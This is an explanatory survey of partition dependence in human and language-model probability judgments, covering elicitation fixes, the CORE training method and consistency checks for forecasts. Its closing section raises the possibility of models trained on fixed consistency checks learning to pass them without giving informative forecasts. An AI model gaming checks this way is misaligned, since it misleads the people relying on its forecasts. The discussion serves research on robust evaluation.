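Suppose a judge believes Sunday has a probability of 0.20 of being the hottest day of the week. With λ = 0.7, the judge would say 0.29 when asked a yes/no question and 0.183 when given a list of all seven days. If the judge answers the yes/no question first and gives that answer a fifth of the weight in the list answer, the list answer becomes 0.204, and solving the two equations gives a belief of 0.22 instead of 0.20.

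Prava and colleagues fitted their model to two sets of expert answers. The bias varied with the order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same page. Anchoring persisted even in carefully designed surveys, so the researchers suggest estimating the biases and correcting for them. Carryover from one question to the next is also a problem for the subtraction method in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which assumes that only the prior cancels.

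The analyst can also let the judge set the boundaries between categories. For example, the analyst asks the judge for a temperature that Sunday's high is equally likely to be above or below, then asks the judge to split each of those two ranges into equally likely parts. The bias towards equal shares doesn't distort these judgments, because a category that should get 1/2 still gets λ/2 + (1 − λ)/2 = 1/2.

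Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, tested a method based on such comparisons. Two events are exchangeable for someone who doesn't mind swapping the prizes attached to them, and if the two cover every possibility, that person's probability for each is 1/2. The method avoided source dependence, a preference for betting on some events because of what one knows about the process behind them. Partition dependence could still affect it if one event's description names more parts than the other's. The method also needs a judge who knows something about the subject, since every boundary would have looked equally good to the students who put all their weight on the prior when judging the Jakarta index.

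There is better evidence that giving people knowledge reduces partition dependence. In the experiment with flashing shapes, extra repetitions reduced the bias, and because the true frequencies were known, a smaller bias there meant more accurate estimates.

Warnings seem to have little effect. Students in the first fault-tree experiment were warned but still greatly underestimated "all other problems". Every group got a warning, so it may have helped a little. Fox and Clemen's students still showed partition dependence after seeing for themselves that the ranges were arbitrary.

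### Lower and upper probabilities

A judge who is unsure which partition to use could give a range instead of a single number. For the hottest-day question, a range from 1/7 to 1/2 would cover both ignorance priors.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (Smithson and Segale, 2009) tested whether people use ranges this way. In two studies, people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability, and both bounds still depended on the partition. But when the question suggested one partition and the correct answer required another, some people widened their ranges to cover both.

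So a range can show a conflict that a single number would hide, but only for some judges. If a company has a risk limit of 10% and an evaluator answers "between 6% and 13%", the company still has to choose which end to compare with the limit. Using the upper end would be cautious, but the upper end would also change with the form.

### Changing how a model is asked

Noh and colleagues tested several fixes that don't change a model's weights. The table shows how much a d3 model's answers to regrouped questions disagreed with its answers to the original ones. It also shows the model's calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. All figures are in points.

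| Method | Disagreement, 0.85 billion parameters | Disagreement, 8.4 billion | Calibration error, 0.85 billion | Calibration error, 8.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14.8 | 15.0 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 14.6 | 14.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Averaging two option orders | 14.2 | 14.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Sorting the options by their text | 13.9 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| One yes/no question per option | 11.6 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 11.7 |

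Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one number, chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy. It can't change which option has the highest score. In the guitar example, the fitted temperature of 1.33 raises the merged option's probability only from 0.31 to 0.35. The method did cut the smallest model's calibration error by two thirds, which shows that calibration has little to do with partition dependence.

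Asking a yes/no question about each option and rescaling the answers to sum to 1 worked better, but it took 3.75 requests per question on average and made the larger model's calibration much worse.

Where possible, a better fix is to ask the original question and add the probabilities of the options that a merged option contains. This guarantees that the merged and original answers agree, provided the software uses the same original answers each time. It also improved accuracy when Noh and colleagues averaged the answers over three orders, from 60.8% to 63.6% in the smallest model and from 72.6% to 75.5% in the larger one. However, the method requires identifying the original options in each merged option, which is easy for "5 or 8" and harder for "left half". Any bias in the detailed answers also carries over to the sums.

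Asking about related events together can make a language model's written forecasts more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar usually asked GPT-OSS-120B each of their 14 questions about a stock's return in a separate conversation. A trader betting at the resulting probabilities could guarantee an average profit of about 0.002 per unit staked. When they asked all 14 questions at once, the profit fell nearly to zero, roughly what rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing events with looser logical connections made the forecasts less coherent.

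This doesn't show that the model had stopped depending on the partition, since all 14 events use the same four bins.

More guidance doesn't always help. Adding the past frequency of each bin to the prompt reduced incoherence, but telling the model to count those frequencies itself and then apply judgment increased it substantially. An irrelevant note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning also made the model less coherent, and some notes increased incoherence about tenfold.

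A prompt can also ask for several estimates instead of one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates with weights and averaged them. The tests covered several biases, including anchoring and the neglect of base rates, but no test changed only the partition. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect reached the size that Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was an increase in error.

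A later experiment tested separately two steps that the method combines. On problems with a known Bayesian answer, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the error by 2.75 points compared with asking for estimates alone. Using the weights to average the five estimates, instead of weighting them equally, changed the error by only 0.05 points. For questions with three options that covered every possibility, asking for all three probabilities together and rescaling them reduced one measure of error, but Jhang could not confirm that accuracy improved.

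### Training on regrouped questions

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to give more probability to the correct option, raised the disagreement in the smallest d3 model from 14.8 to 19.3 points. The model became more confident about each question separately, and merged options that it didn't choose ended up with almost no probability.

Noh and colleagues designed CORE to prevent this by training the model on several forms of the same question. In each training step, the model answers each of four items twice with the original options, in different orders, and twice with the options randomly regrouped, for example by merging two or dropping one.

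All the forms of an item share one target distribution over the original options. It gives a weight of 0.7 to the untrained model's own answer, averaged over the two orders, and 0.3 to the correct label, softened so that the wrong options keep a little probability. Suppose the untrained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and A is correct. The softened label gives A about 0.967 and the others 0.017 each, so the target is:

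- A: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.967 = 0.71
- B: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.017 = 0.075
- C: 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.017 = 0.215

If a regrouping merges A and B, the target for "A or B" is the sum, 0.785. If it drops an option, CORE rescales the probabilities of the remaining options.

CORE then draws 16 answers at random from the model's current probabilities and gives each one a reward:

reward = ln(target probability / model's probability)

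Suppose the model gives "A or B" only 0.45 and C 0.55. Answering "A or B" gets a reward of ln(0.785/0.45) = 0.56, and answering C gets ln(0.215/0.55) = −0.94. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely, so probability moves from C to "A or B". Once the model matches the target, every reward is zero and the model can't gain more by changing its probabilities. The pilot reward that made the model overrate merged options used only the logarithm of the target probability, so the model could keep gaining by moving more probability to the most likely group.

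The random draws were unnecessary for short lists. Disagreement was the same when Noh and colleagues directly minimised the difference between the model's answer and the target, so the reduction in disagreement came from the regrouped questions and the shared target.

The table compares training methods on the smallest model. Overall accuracy includes regrouped questions, while the last column covers only questions in their original form.

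| Training | Disagreement (points) | Calibration error (points) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 5.6 | 60.8% | 59.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.3 | 21.3 | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with regrouped questions | 10.4 | 16.0 | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the untrained model | 9.4 | 2.3 | 69.0% | 66.9% |
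| CORE | 5.8 | 1.7 | 67.1% | 64.6% |

CORE is the most coherent but not the most accurate. A developer who always asks questions in their original form and uses only the top answer would do better with ordinary fine-tuning. CORE makes more sense when software uses the probabilities themselves or lets users write their own options. With a threshold of 0.5, CORE reduced the share of merged options that led to a conflicting decision from 18.6% to 7.4%.

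Noh and colleagues chose CORE's settings using the same questions they tested it on, which may make it look slightly better than it is. This probably doesn't explain its advantage, because the two label weights closest to the one they chose also produced less disagreement than any rival method.

The improvement held at all five model sizes, where CORE left 4.1 to 5.8 points of disagreement and raised overall accuracy by 3.2 to 6.3 points. Calibration improved in the two smallest models but got worse in the largest, where calibration error rose from 1.7 to 3.2 points.

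CORE used only the wording "X or Y" in training. When questions instead used "one of", "either" or "any of", disagreement in the smallest model stayed between 6.6 and 7.0 points. With a slash between the options, it was 11.7, still down from 17.9. Training on a different set of images and questions left 8.3 points of disagreement and barely improved accuracy, so coherence carried over better than accuracy. Broad names such as "left half", which are common on real forms, remain untested.

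The training also sometimes overcorrects. Before it, almost all the large errors on merged pairs were underestimates. Afterwards there were about a third as many large errors, and nearly half were overestimates.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

Paleka and colleagues designed their ten checks for forecasts whose outcomes nobody will know for years. A program takes a forecasting question, has a language model write logically related ones, and asks the forecaster each one separately. It then computes the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against all the answers. A set of answers fails if this profit is at least as large as it would be for a forecaster who gave an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. On questions from forecasting websites, the reasoning model o1-mini failed the check comparing an event with its opposite 58% of the time.

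The same calculation produced the corrected forecasts for GPT-4o-mini. These forecasts did better on the check that had guided the correction, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scores models on whether their probabilities are consistent across mutually exclusive outcomes and across chains of events, such as bitcoin passing $200,000 and then $220,000. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast events and then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks. The guaranteed profit from betting against the model's inconsistent forecasts fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the check for "A and B", but the model got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1.

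*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* trains a second model to correct the forecasts of the first, GPT-5.1 with web search. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite event, other outcomes that completed a partition, and broader or narrower versions of the event, among others. The second model, which was smaller, read all the forecasts with the reasoning behind them and produced new ones. Its training penalised inaccuracy, inconsistency and departures from the original forecasts about equally.

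The table shows results on 1,587 forecasting questions, most drawn from economic and other datasets. A lower Brier score means better accuracy. The last column covers partitions of two or more outcomes.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in partition errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained corrector | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
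| Trained on ten forecasts of one question, with no related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Least-squares projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the accuracy gain but little of the consistency, while removing the penalty for inconsistency eliminated most of the consistency but little of the accuracy gain. The related questions weren't needed for accuracy, since training on ten forecasts of the same question did about as well.

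Plain averaging did not have a significantly worse Brier score than the trained corrector, but it reduced errors on partitions of three or more outcomes by only 21%. Averaging helps when a model's answers vary between runs. It made little difference in Andrews and Sarkar's test, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the questions.

### What coherence buys

A model can become coherent without correcting a mistake. One of Noh and colleagues' questions asks how many televisions hang on a wall. The correct answer is none, because the only television stands on a cabinet. Before CORE training, the smallest d3 model gave "1" a probability of 0.93 but "1 or 3" a probability of 0.43. Training raised the probability of "1 or 3" to 0.94, which is consistent with the original 0.93 for "1" but further from the correct value of 0.

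Noh and colleagues also ran CORE without correct labels in its target, to see how much coherence alone contributes to accuracy. Disagreement fell to 5.5 points, slightly lower than with labels. Overall accuracy rose from 60.8% to 64.3%, but accuracy on the original questions rose only from 59.6% to 61.1%. So coherence improves answers mainly where the regrouping had caused the mistake, and most of CORE's gain on the original questions came from the correct labels.

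More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's study, rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But the most incoherent model's guaranteed loss was about 100 times the least incoherent model's, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More capable models are probably both more coherent and more accurate, which would produce the correlation even if making a given model more coherent did not improve its accuracy.

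Developers who train models to pass consistency checks could end up with models that pass without making informative forecasts. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is perfectly consistent on an event and its opposite, on paraphrases, and on the law of total probability. It would fail on three exclusive outcomes, where its answers sum to 150%, but a model trained on a fixed set of checks might learn a less obvious way to pass all of them. CORE did not use the simplest such method, spreading probability evenly, since its average confidence in its top answer stayed the same.

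Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses such an adversary in training to search for contradictions instead of working through a fixed list. This makes the checks harder to game, but the adversary still can't detect errors that are consistent with each other.
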